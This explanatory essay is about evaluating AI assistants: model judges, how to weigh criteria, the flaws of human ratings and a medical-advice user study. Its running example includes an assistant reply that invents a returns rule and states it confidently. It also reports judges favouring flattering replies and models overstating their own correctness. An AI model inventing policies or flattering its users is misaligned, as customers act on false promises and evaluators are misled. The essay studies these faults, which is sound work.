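Each criterion in a profile needs its own correction. Assessors could mark clarity, usefulness and fidelity on the same 100 replies, but a model judge would reduce the number of human judgements needed by a different amount for each. With the correlations that Mukherjee and colleagues found between models and people, the reduction would be at most about 18 per cent for task quality and 4 per cent for linguistic acceptability. If the shop wanted equally precise results for both, linguistic acceptability would largely determine how many replies people had to read.

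Any fault in the human ratings also carries over into the corrected score. If the assessors mark friendly replies as accurate without checking the policy, the correction will move the judge's average towards their mistaken ratings. Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowd workers can also be biased evaluators, whose ratings need correcting against more reliable ones.

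## Whether several qualities fit on one scale

A human sample can correct the average for each criterion, but the shop then has several corrected averages and still has to pick a winner. Some people would merge them into a single number. Others prefer to keep them separate as a profile, arguing that the merged number depends on choices that the marks don't determine.

Suppose assessors mark the three replies to the customer on day 34 from 0 to 10 for usefulness, clarity and conformity (how well a reply fits the returns policy and its purpose). The lower half of the table shows each reply's total under three sets of weights, listed in the same order, followed by its lowest mark.

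| | Reply A (refuses) | Reply B (grants, explains) | Reply C (grants, invents a rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Clarity | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Conformity | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Equal weights | 6.7 | **7.3** | 6.7 |
| Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 | **7.6** |
| Weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | **7.9** | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Lowest mark | 4 | **6** | 2 |

Every reply comes first under one of the three sets of weights. The Denver police could discard most of their bullets because some other bullet was both more effective and less harmful. Here no reply is at least as good as another on all three criteria, so the weights decide the result. Under the second set, a point of usefulness counts as much as two and a half points of conformity. Reply C, which contains the invented rule, beats reply B because it gains 1.4 for usefulness and clarity and loses only 1.2 for conformity.

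### Minimum rules and pass marks

The shop could avoid this by ranking replies on their lowest mark, which puts B first and C last. But the other marks then don't count, so a reply with 6 for all three criteria would tie with B. The rule also treats a 6 for clarity as equal to a 6 for conformity, though the assessors may never have compared the two scales.

A pass mark deals with the invented rule more directly. If the shop rejects any reply that scores below 5 for conformity, C fails whatever the weights. B then wins under the first two sets of weights and A under the third, so the shop still needs weights to choose between them. The result also depends on the pass mark chosen, since a pass mark of 7.5 would remove A as well.

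A fixed pass mark is risky with a model judge because judges differ in strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on tasks that included labelling 600 answers as accurate or not. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. Evaluators would have to reset the pass mark for every new judge or prompt.

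### When a weighted sum is legitimate

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard condition for adding up criteria in a 1976 textbook and called it mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines it as the requirement that trade-offs among any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the others.

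Suppose two replies have the same mark for conformity, but one has 7 for usefulness and 5 for clarity, and the other has 5 and 9. In a weighted sum, the second reply scores higher if clarity has more than half the weight of usefulness. The conformity mark adds the same amount to both totals, so the same reply scores higher whether both conform well or badly.

The shop's manager might disagree. She may prefer the clearer of two replies when both follow the policy, but the vaguer one when both invent a returns rule, because a customer who understands a false promise is more likely to act on it. No set of weights can reproduce both preferences. The manager could restore the condition by redefining the criteria, for instance by counting clarity only for true statements, or she could reject false replies before adding up the scores.

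Even when the condition holds, it justifies only a sum of suitably rescaled marks. A weighted average of the raw marks also requires every point within a scale to count equally, so that going from 2 to 3 for conformity matters exactly as much as going from 8 to 9.

Averaging over many emails also requires the gaps between scores to reflect how much better one reply is than another, not just which is better, because a large gain on one email can cancel small losses on several others. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications cite mutual preferential independence to justify a sum without mentioning these further assumptions about strength of preference.

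### Strict priority

Some people would refuse to trade conformity for anything. They would rank replies by conformity and look at usefulness only to break ties. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used this kind of ordering, which works like the alphabetical order of words in a dictionary, to show that a perfectly consistent ranking may have no numerical score at all. The argument assumes that marks can take any value between 0 and 10, including values such as 5.0137, and that some score reproduces the ranking:

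1. Among replies with a conformity of exactly 5, one with a usefulness of 10 must score higher than one with a usefulness of 0. There is therefore a gap between their scores, and a similar gap for every other level of conformity.
2. These gaps cannot overlap, because every reply with a conformity of 5.1 must score higher than every reply with a conformity of 5.
3. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), and no two gaps share one.
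4. There would then be at least as many fractions as levels of conformity. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and they can prove that no such list contains every value between 0 and 10. The assumed score therefore cannot exist.

The shop can avoid this result by using whole marks. With 11 possible marks for each criterion, it can calculate 121 × conformity + 11 × usefulness + clarity. Usefulness and clarity together add at most 120, so they cannot make up for a lost point of conformity. Reply B scores 1,062, A scores 900 and C scores 350.

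This number ranks single replies correctly, but its average can mislead. Suppose version 1 of the assistant answers ten emails and scores 8 for conformity on nine of them and 7 on the other, with 9 for usefulness every time. Version 2 always scores 8 for conformity and 5 for usefulness. Both score 6 for clarity on every email. Version 1 has the higher average, 1,060.9 against 1,029, although version 2 conforms better. If the shop multiplied conformity by 1,000 instead of 121, the ranking of single replies would stay the same, but version 2 would have the higher average. A shop that wants to give conformity strict priority should therefore report it separately and compare it first.

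### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

Another way to avoid deciding how much a point should count is to rank the replies on each criterion and, for each pair, prefer the reply that ranks higher on more criteria. B beats A on usefulness and conformity, and C beats B on usefulness and clarity. A and C tie because each wins on one criterion and they have equal marks for clarity. If A had half a point more for clarity, it would beat C by two criteria to one, and each reply would then beat one of the others and lose to the other, leaving no overall winner.

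The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this sort. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks that combine several tasks, with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters. If the tasks can rank three or more models in any combination of ways, no rule for merging those rankings can meet all these conditions:

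- No single task determines the overall ranking by itself.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Popular benchmarks that merge rankings break the last condition. They usually rank models by win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a fourth model joins three others.

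| Number of tasks | Order before, best first | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each and model 3 has seven. With model 4 included, model 1 has 16 wins, model 2 has 19 and model 3 has nine. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, which does not affect the order.) Model 2 is now ahead of model 1, although the original three models rank in the same order on each task as before.

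The theorem does not cover benchmarks that average numerical scores, but Zhang and Hardt found a related weakness in them. Replacing some of a task's answer labels with random ones should keep the models in the same order on that task but move their scores closer together. The task then has less influence on the average, and the overall ranking can change. In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that merge rankings, the more the models' order differed between tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

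Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings might occur, but real metrics are more orderly than that. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for one kind of order in results from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. They checked whether the models could be arranged in a single line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. If such an arrangement exists and the number of metrics is odd, a majority vote of the metrics on each pair of models always gives a consistent ranking. The researchers compared sets of three metrics, some measuring accuracy and others efficiency (running time or length of output).

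| Metrics | Cases with a single peak for each metric | Cases with a consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics all checked an answer against the correct one in some form, so it is hardly surprising that they agreed. Circular rankings appeared when metrics measured different things. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. Even with a single kind of score, models can rank differently depending on the subject. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found substantial variation in rankings across MMLU's subjects.

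When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for one model that beats all the others, and otherwise reporting a shortlist. That is sensible for models that differ in speed and accuracy, but it suits the shop less well because a majority vote treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of six. Reply C beats reply B by two criteria to one because its invented rule loses it only one vote.

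### Accuracy against naturalness

The three replies might conflict only because the assistant is not very good, and a better one might score 10 for everything. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that translation systems cannot avoid such a conflict between accuracy and naturalness. They define accuracy as how well a system's translations capture the meaning of the source or match a reference translation, averaged over many texts. Naturalness is a property of the system's output as a whole, and it is perfect if nobody can reliably tell that output from ordinary writing in the target language.

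Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can be natural without being accurate. It could ignore the source and print random sentences from a newspaper.
2. Now take the most accurate system possible. It uses certain words and constructions with certain frequencies, and it is perfectly natural only if these match ordinary writing exactly. Its frequencies depend on the source texts, while ordinary writing in the target language does not, so an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence.
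3. For each level of naturalness, find the most accurate system that reaches at least that level. Raising the level rules out some systems and lets in no new ones, so the best available accuracy can only fall or stay the same.
4. Mix two of these systems by choosing between them at random for each text. The mixture has the average of their accuracies, and on many measures of naturalness it is at least as natural as their average. The curve of best results therefore bulges outwards, and near either end a small gain in one quality costs more and more of the other.

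Accuracy and naturalness can conflict in translation, as with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits the fact that the teacher is a woman. Including that fact, as in "My female teacher is nice", makes the English sound odd.

The formal theorem covers only the last two steps, and a flat line with no conflict would satisfy it. The conflict comes from the second step, which is an argument about what is likely and does not estimate how severe the conflict is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan. The second step also assumes that the standard for natural writing has nothing to do with translation. For people who prefer to use human translations as the standard, Flamich and colleagues prove a related result that holds if a source text can have more than one translation.

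The theorem also does not apply to individual texts. Flamich and colleagues accept that many translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent, so the teacher example shows only how the two qualities can conflict in some sentences. The shop's assistant could still write a clear and faithful reply to the customer on day 34.

The researchers tested the theory on English-German texts from the 2024 WMT competition. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to produce 1,024 candidate translations of each text. They scored the candidates for accuracy with COMET and an older metric, and for naturalness by the probability a language model assigned to the wording. They then picked the best candidate for each text under a wide range of weightings of accuracy and naturalness. More accuracy meant less naturalness, and the curve relating the two bulged as predicted. But picking candidates this way always produces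 such a curve, unless the same candidates score best for both qualities. The test therefore confirms that the two scores favour different translations, but adds little further support for the theory.

Flamich and colleagues split the errors that human MQM annotators had marked into accuracy errors and fluency errors, and scored each competing system on both. The two scores rose together among weaker systems, but among the best, systems that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, most clearly for English-German and Japanese-Chinese. Unbabel's system, which its developers had evidently tuned for COMET, led on the automated metrics and had strong accuracy, but its fluency suffered and human raters preferred other systems.

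This pattern fits the theory, but some of it would appear even if the theory were wrong. If an analyst looks only at systems with high totals, a system with a modest score for accuracy must have a high score for fluency to be included. There were also few systems near the top, and the researchers read the pattern from plots.

### How the conflict affects the choice of metrics

In a follow-up, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) examined five sets of MQM ratings from 2023 and 2024. Depending on the set, 26 to 33 per cent of system pairs had one system ahead on accuracy and the other ahead on fluency. A single score can match only one of those two rankings for each such pair.

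The total MQM score ranked 96 per cent of pairs in the same order as accuracy errors alone, compared with 76 per cent for fluency errors alone. Shayegh and colleagues explain that in a sum of two scores, the one that varies more has more influence on the ranking, and the variance between systems was about three times as large for accuracy as for fluency (0.36 against 0.12). The shop could make the same mistake by giving clarity and conformity equal weights. If every version of its assistant scored between 6 and 7 for clarity but between 2 and 8 for conformity, the average would rank the versions almost entirely by conformity.

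Accuracy may vary more because annotators treat accuracy errors as more serious, which is a considered judgement about translation, or because of which systems happened to enter the competition. The researchers wanted to remove only the second influence, so they built artificial systems from the existing translations. One system took the most accurate translation of every segment, another took the second most accurate, and so on. They did the same for fluency and then ranked the automated metrics again using all these systems.

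The order of the metrics changed. One version of CometKiwi, a metric related to COMET that needs no reference translation, fell from first to seventh out of 13, while a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained themselves rose from seventh to third. In the original data, CometKiwi had scored the more accurate translation higher in 78 per cent of the conflicting pairs, and this version of MetricX had done so in 58 per cent.

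The new ranking of metrics is not necessarily the right one, because no real competition would contain these artificial systems. A publisher of legal documents might well want a metric that gives more weight to accuracy. But a developer who picks the metric that agrees best with total MQM scores also accepts a weighting of the two qualities that depends partly on which systems were entered in the competition.

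### Criteria that collapse into one

A profile avoids these problems only if its criteria measure different things. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined whether the criteria do so when a model is the judge. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. Four judge models compared replies with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict.

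For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so reporting five scores would have added little information to reporting one. Judging each criterion in isolation changed the scores a good deal but left the ranking of models the same, so the researchers do not attribute the high correlations to asking for all the scores at once. Conciseness was more distinct than the other criteria, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

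The overall verdicts did not follow from the five marks either. Feuer and colleagues found the formula that best predicted each judge's verdicts from its own marks, then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts it left unexplained.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
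| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The rest could be random error, or it could reflect standards that are not in the rubric. Earlier studies that Chehbouni and colleagues review give some support to the second explanation. In one, models often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and in another they gave some criteria more weight than others without being told to.

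When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings, as the benchmark does, the five criteria explained almost all the variation. They conclude that the conversion hides uncertainty. But averaging over hundreds of requests also cancels random error, so a ranking of models can be tidy even when verdicts on single replies are erratic. These judges are small or old by current standards, and the study covers only one benchmark. Newer judges may separate criteria better, but the shop should check the correlations before it pays for a profile.

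### When one number loses little

Defenders of a single number can cite these correlations as support. If criteria rise and fall together, merging them discards very little information, and the choice of weights hardly matters. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated variables, X and Y, whose totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. More generally, if X and Y are equally spread out and have correlation r, the totals correlate at (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r).

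| Correlation between the two criteria | Correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.93 | 0.99 |

If two criteria correlate at 0.93, two managers could disagree about which one deserves double weight and still produce almost identical rankings, but at −0.8 their rankings would be unrelated. In translation, Shayegh and colleagues found that one system was ahead on both accuracy and fluency in roughly 70 per cent of the system pairs they counted, so any positive weights would pick the same winner in those pairs. A single number is therefore a reasonable way to weed out poor versions of the shop's assistant. The weights matter most among the best versions, which the shop will find hardest to choose between and whose qualities are more likely to conflict.

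The defence also depends on why the marks correlate. Good assistants may write replies that are both clear and faithful, or the judge may give any reply that reads well a high mark for conformity. The shop could test this by inserting an invented rule into some clear replies and checking whether only the conformity mark falls. Agreement with human labels would be weaker evidence, because *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers blind to the quality in question still reproduced between 55 and 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets.

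Even a real correlation can have exceptions. Clarity and conformity might rise together in 990 of 1,000 replies while the other ten were like reply C. The equal-weight average could still rank versions of the assistant well, but it would give each of those ten replies 6.7, the same score as an honest refusal.

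## Whether human ratings are a sound standard

The shop relies on the people who gave the marks, whether it merges those marks or reports them separately. Researchers who use human ratings to train, test or correct automated metrics also rely on their assessors. If assessors overlook mistakes in confidently worded replies, the metrics may fail to detect them too.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what influences people's overall ratings of a text. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A second group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors, such as whether the text was factually wrong, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request.

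The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the first group's marks from the second group's answers. Refusing a request lowered the overall mark most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less. Four of the ten types of error had no effect in the formula, but each occurred in under 1 per cent of the texts, so the data can't show whether people care about them. The shop's assistant could likewise begin inventing more rules while its average overall mark stayed high.

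In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more when the text sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although good texts may simply tend to sound more confident.

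The crowd workers were not professional fact-checkers, and they were judged against the work of researchers who expected this result. The models also date from 2023. The experiment is good evidence that tone can distort ratings, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for trained assessors reading replies from a current model.

Later evidence suggests that some stylistic features mislead model judges more than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared replies with versions altered to be more flattering, vague or full of jargon. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, as they would if flattery made no difference, while model judges preferred it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Model judges also liked vague replies more than people did. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated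 how often its answers were correct. It measured the models' reported confidence rather than their tone, but assessors should still expect some wrong answers to sound confident.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one impression of a person or a text influences every separate mark. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they showed crowd workers some texts that answered a different request from the one given. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that workers formed an early opinion of each text and let it affect their other answers. Asking about each error separately did not prevent this.

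The effect of a rater's general impression on separate marks is hard to measure. Students who write grammatically often argue well too, so a high correlation between marks for grammar and argument may reflect the essays' real quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, addresses this by estimating how good each essay is, how strict each rater is and how hard each criterion is, then using these estimates to calculate an expected value for every mark. If a rater's marks for grammar and argument tend to exceed their expected values on the same essays, the rater's general impression is probably affecting both.

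Sunkavalli's audit, dated August 2026, was pre-registered, which means that the hypotheses and rules of analysis were fixed before data collection began. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for a Brazilian national exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays, each of which already had marks from two trained people. (The provider had withdrawn the twelfth model by then.)

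The planned analysis compared the models' halo on the Portuguese essays with people's halo on two sets of the English essays. The models averaged 0.26 and the people 0.15, where 0 means no halo, so the models appeared worse. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and the models showed less halo than the people.

| English essays | Model judges | The two human raters |
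|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When Sunkavalli analysed the human marks alone, people's halo was between 0.00 and 0.26, but it was between 0.36 and 0.59 when the calculation combined the same human marks with the models' marks. Sunkavalli therefore warns that halo figures cannot be compared between studies that use different essays, criteria or methods of calibration. The second analysis doesn't settle the question either, because Sunkavalli ran it only after seeing the first result.

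In the audit, people had a clearer advantage over the models on strictness. On the English essays, the two trained raters' average marks differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. Strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the 11 models as between the two raters, even after allowing for the wider range a larger group usually has. On three of the four sets of English essays, the raters' marks were also closer to each other than any model's marks were to theirs.

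Correlations do not show such differences in strictness. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 models' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest model's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient one's on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

### Repeating human evaluations

If human ratings are to serve as a standard, a second team that follows the same procedure should reach the same conclusion. The ReproHum project set out to test this by having laboratories repeat published evaluations of language systems. As Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe, the organisers found it hard to obtain enough experiments to repeat:

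1. A search for papers from 2018 to 2022 produced 177 candidates.
2. The organisers removed papers without a new human evaluation, and those that would cost too much or needed specialists such as doctors. This left 116.
3. They wrote to the authors of all 116, and 39 per cent replied.
4. Only 20 papers' authors could supply enough information to continue. Many of the others had changed jobs, and nobody had kept the files.
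5. The organisers chose six experiments and found flaws in five of them.

In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment selected. In some, the software loaded the wrong systems' outputs, so people rated the wrong texts. In others, researchers excluded participants without a rule for doing so, or published incorrect figures.

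*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that other researchers could repeat about 5 per cent of human evaluations from public information alone, and about 20 per cent with the original authors' help. It also reviews earlier repeat studies, none of which reproduced all of the original study's rankings of systems, although the rankings on individual criteria matched in three of 13 comparisons.

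More recent repeats have gone better. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. The last column shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original experiment.

| What people judged | People in each repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in meaning to a source text | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
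| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Meaning preserved after a change of style | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Truth of scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats kept the whole ranking. In the repeat of the style experiment, the system that had originally come first, with a score of 90 out of 100, came last, with 46. The original researchers had given the organisers detailed information about all six experiments, so an ordinary published evaluation is probably harder to repeat.

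A ranking can stay the same even when the scores change. In the third row, one system's average readability fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the other system and the human-written texts also scored lower, so the order did not change. The shop could therefore trust a panel to judge which version of its assistant is clearer without trusting it to judge whether clarity has risen since last year's panel.

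Where repeats disagreed with the original or with each other, the organisers gave the same task to language models. The models' results supported the original result on definitions, and supported both the original and one of the two repeats on overall quality. Their results on the change of style were inconclusive. This is weak evidence about which people were right, because models share many mistakes and could all have agreed with the wrong group.

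Newer papers still leave out much of what another team would need to repeat the evaluation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 procedural details. The median paper reported seven, even though any information about a detail counted as reporting it. Only about half the papers included the instructions given to raters, and 46 per cent reported how much the raters agreed.

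### Mistakes and defensible differences

Low agreement between assessors can mean that some of them made mistakes. Training helps, and so does adding assessors. If each assessor independently gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of replies, the majority of three will be right on about 90 per cent and the majority of five on about 94 per cent.

But assessors may also disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. According to *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, this can happen when an instruction is ambiguous because it lacks context, or when a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Suppose the shop asks whether reply B, which grants the refund on day 34, complies with the returns policy. An assessor could reasonably say no because of the 30-day limit, or yes because the refund fits the rule's purpose. Adding assessors would give a more precise estimate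 of how many hold each view, but would not reveal a correct answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of making people choose one answer when more than one may be reasonable. It compares this forced choice with a "response set", in which people select every answer they consider reasonable.

For example, three of the shop's ten assessors might accept only yes, two might accept only no, and five might accept both. If each assessor must pick one answer, the result depends on which answer those five pick.

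| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors who consider the answer reasonable | 8 | 7 |
| Forced choice, if the five pick no | 3 | 7 |
| Forced choice, if the five pick yes | 8 | 2 |

The same opinions can therefore produce a clear majority for either verdict. Recording only the majority's verdict also hides its size, so a vote of seven to three looks the same as a unanimous one. About 30 per cent of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed explained how they resolved disagreements, and majority voting was the most common method.

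Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

θ gives the share of people whose considered view matches each possible response set. E describes mistakes, such as overlooking a reasonable answer, and F describes how people choose when they accept more than one. O is the resulting share of votes for each answer. The researchers prove that even if nobody makes a mistake, an analyst cannot in general recover θ from O when the permitted answers don't cover every response set. In the example, the votes supply only one independent figure, the share who said yes, but the analyst needs two, the share who accept only yes and the share who accept only no. Adding a third option, "both are reasonable", would solve the problem.

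Forced choices can also lead the shop to pick the wrong model judge. Suppose the five undecided assessors answer no, making the official verdict on reply B no. One model rates both answers as reasonable but always outputs yes in such cases, so the shop marks it wrong. Another rates only no as reasonable, so the shop marks it right, although eight of the ten assessors would have accepted yes.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, forced choices affected the selection of judges more than human mistakes did. Human mistakes tend to affect all the candidate judges' scores in a similar way, whereas each judge may have its own tendency when two answers seem reasonable. When raters had an option for being undecided, one rating per item was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item without that option.

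The researchers also tested five models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The original raters' answers did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Nobody had measured this share, and the size of the problem depended on it. If it was 20 per cent or less, the usual method still picked the best judge. At 30 per cent, the method picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched people's decisions to allow or block a comment 55 per cent of the time, whereas Mistral Small would have matched them 84 per cent of the time.

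The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that judges chosen by standard methods performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen using response sets. That is the worst case, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

To get a rough idea of why its assessors disagree, the shop could ask them to judge some replies again a few weeks later. Assessors who change their own verdicts are probably making mistakes or guessing. If each assessor repeats the same verdict but they still disagree with one another, they are probably interpreting the question differently. A single agreement figure doesn't show which is happening. Some of the disagreements between the GDPval experts, for instance, may have been over equally good pieces of work.

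### What structure can correct

Supporters of structured human evaluation could say that these faults come from careless studies. Only 22 per cent of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed described any procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training or a pilot study.

The repeated experiments give this defence some support. Belz and colleagues list 26 from 2023 to 2025 and report how far the original and repeated scores varied, roughly as a percentage of their average. The variation was under 10 per cent in eight experiments, between 10 and 30 per cent in 13, and above 30 per cent in five. It was generally lower in experiments with more people, and stayed below 23 per cent in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven. It was also somewhat lower when people compared texts than when they rated them directly, averaging 16 per cent against 23. But the experiments differed in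 many other ways, so these patterns don't prove that having more people or using comparisons reduced the variation.

The two worst results came from asking people to count things, such as contradicted facts. This is a concern for procedures like MQM, whose annotators differed greatly in how many errors they marked. But a percentage measure exaggerates variation when the average count is small. People also counted supported facts much more consistently in one of these experiments.

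More assessors won't help if confident wording misleads all of them. A separate question about accuracy won't help either, since the crowd workers who missed assertive errors were answering such a question. Assessors need to check the facts, so the shop could require them to find the relevant line in the returns policy before they mark a reply as accurate. This would expose the 60-day rule in reply C, however confidently the assistant stated it.

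The best evidence of a remedy for the halo effect comes from models. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The shop could similarly ask its assessors to mark every reply for clarity before marking any for conformity, though this would take longer and the audit did not test it on people.

Differences in strictness are easier to correct. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate how harsh each model was, then adjusted the model's other marks by that amount. At a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges had wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays. After the adjustment it wrongly failed 10 per cent but wrongly passed 16 per cent, so it was still unfit to decide alone. The adjustment also stops being valid when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points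 lower on average than version 4.5.

Both people and models can rate inconsistently. MQM annotators often scored the same segments differently two months later, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that some model judges' scores varied almost arbitrarily from one run to the next. The model judges in Sunkavalli's study were much steadier, and one or two runs were enough for a consistent score. Much of the remaining variation came from a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Averaging repeated runs made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

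Structure can also remove reasonable disagreement. If the shop tells its assessors to follow the policy's purpose, nearly all of them will pass reply B, and a model judge given the same instruction probably will too. The assessors will agree just as closely that reply B fails if they are told to follow the policy's wording.

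## Whether scores for usefulness and clarity predict what readers can do

Assessors who agree that a reply is clear can still be wrong about whether a customer will understand it. As an outcome measure, the shop could give the reply to readers who don't know the returns policy and ask them whether the customer will get a refund, what she must do next and by what date. Model judges agree only weakly with people about how useful a text is for its task, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the people were right.

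### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms such as a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

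The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website. Everyone picked a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

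| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people with a model, and was more likely to name a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times theirs.

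Some of the gap in the first column may come from the number of conditions listed. In conversation the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, while their users listed 1.33, and a longer list is more likely to contain a correct one. But models and users each gave a single course of action, and GPT-4o and Command R+ still did better on it alone than with users, though for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance.

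Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their score when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. About 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those the users finally listed. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", which fits the evidence that assertive wording makes errors harder to notice.

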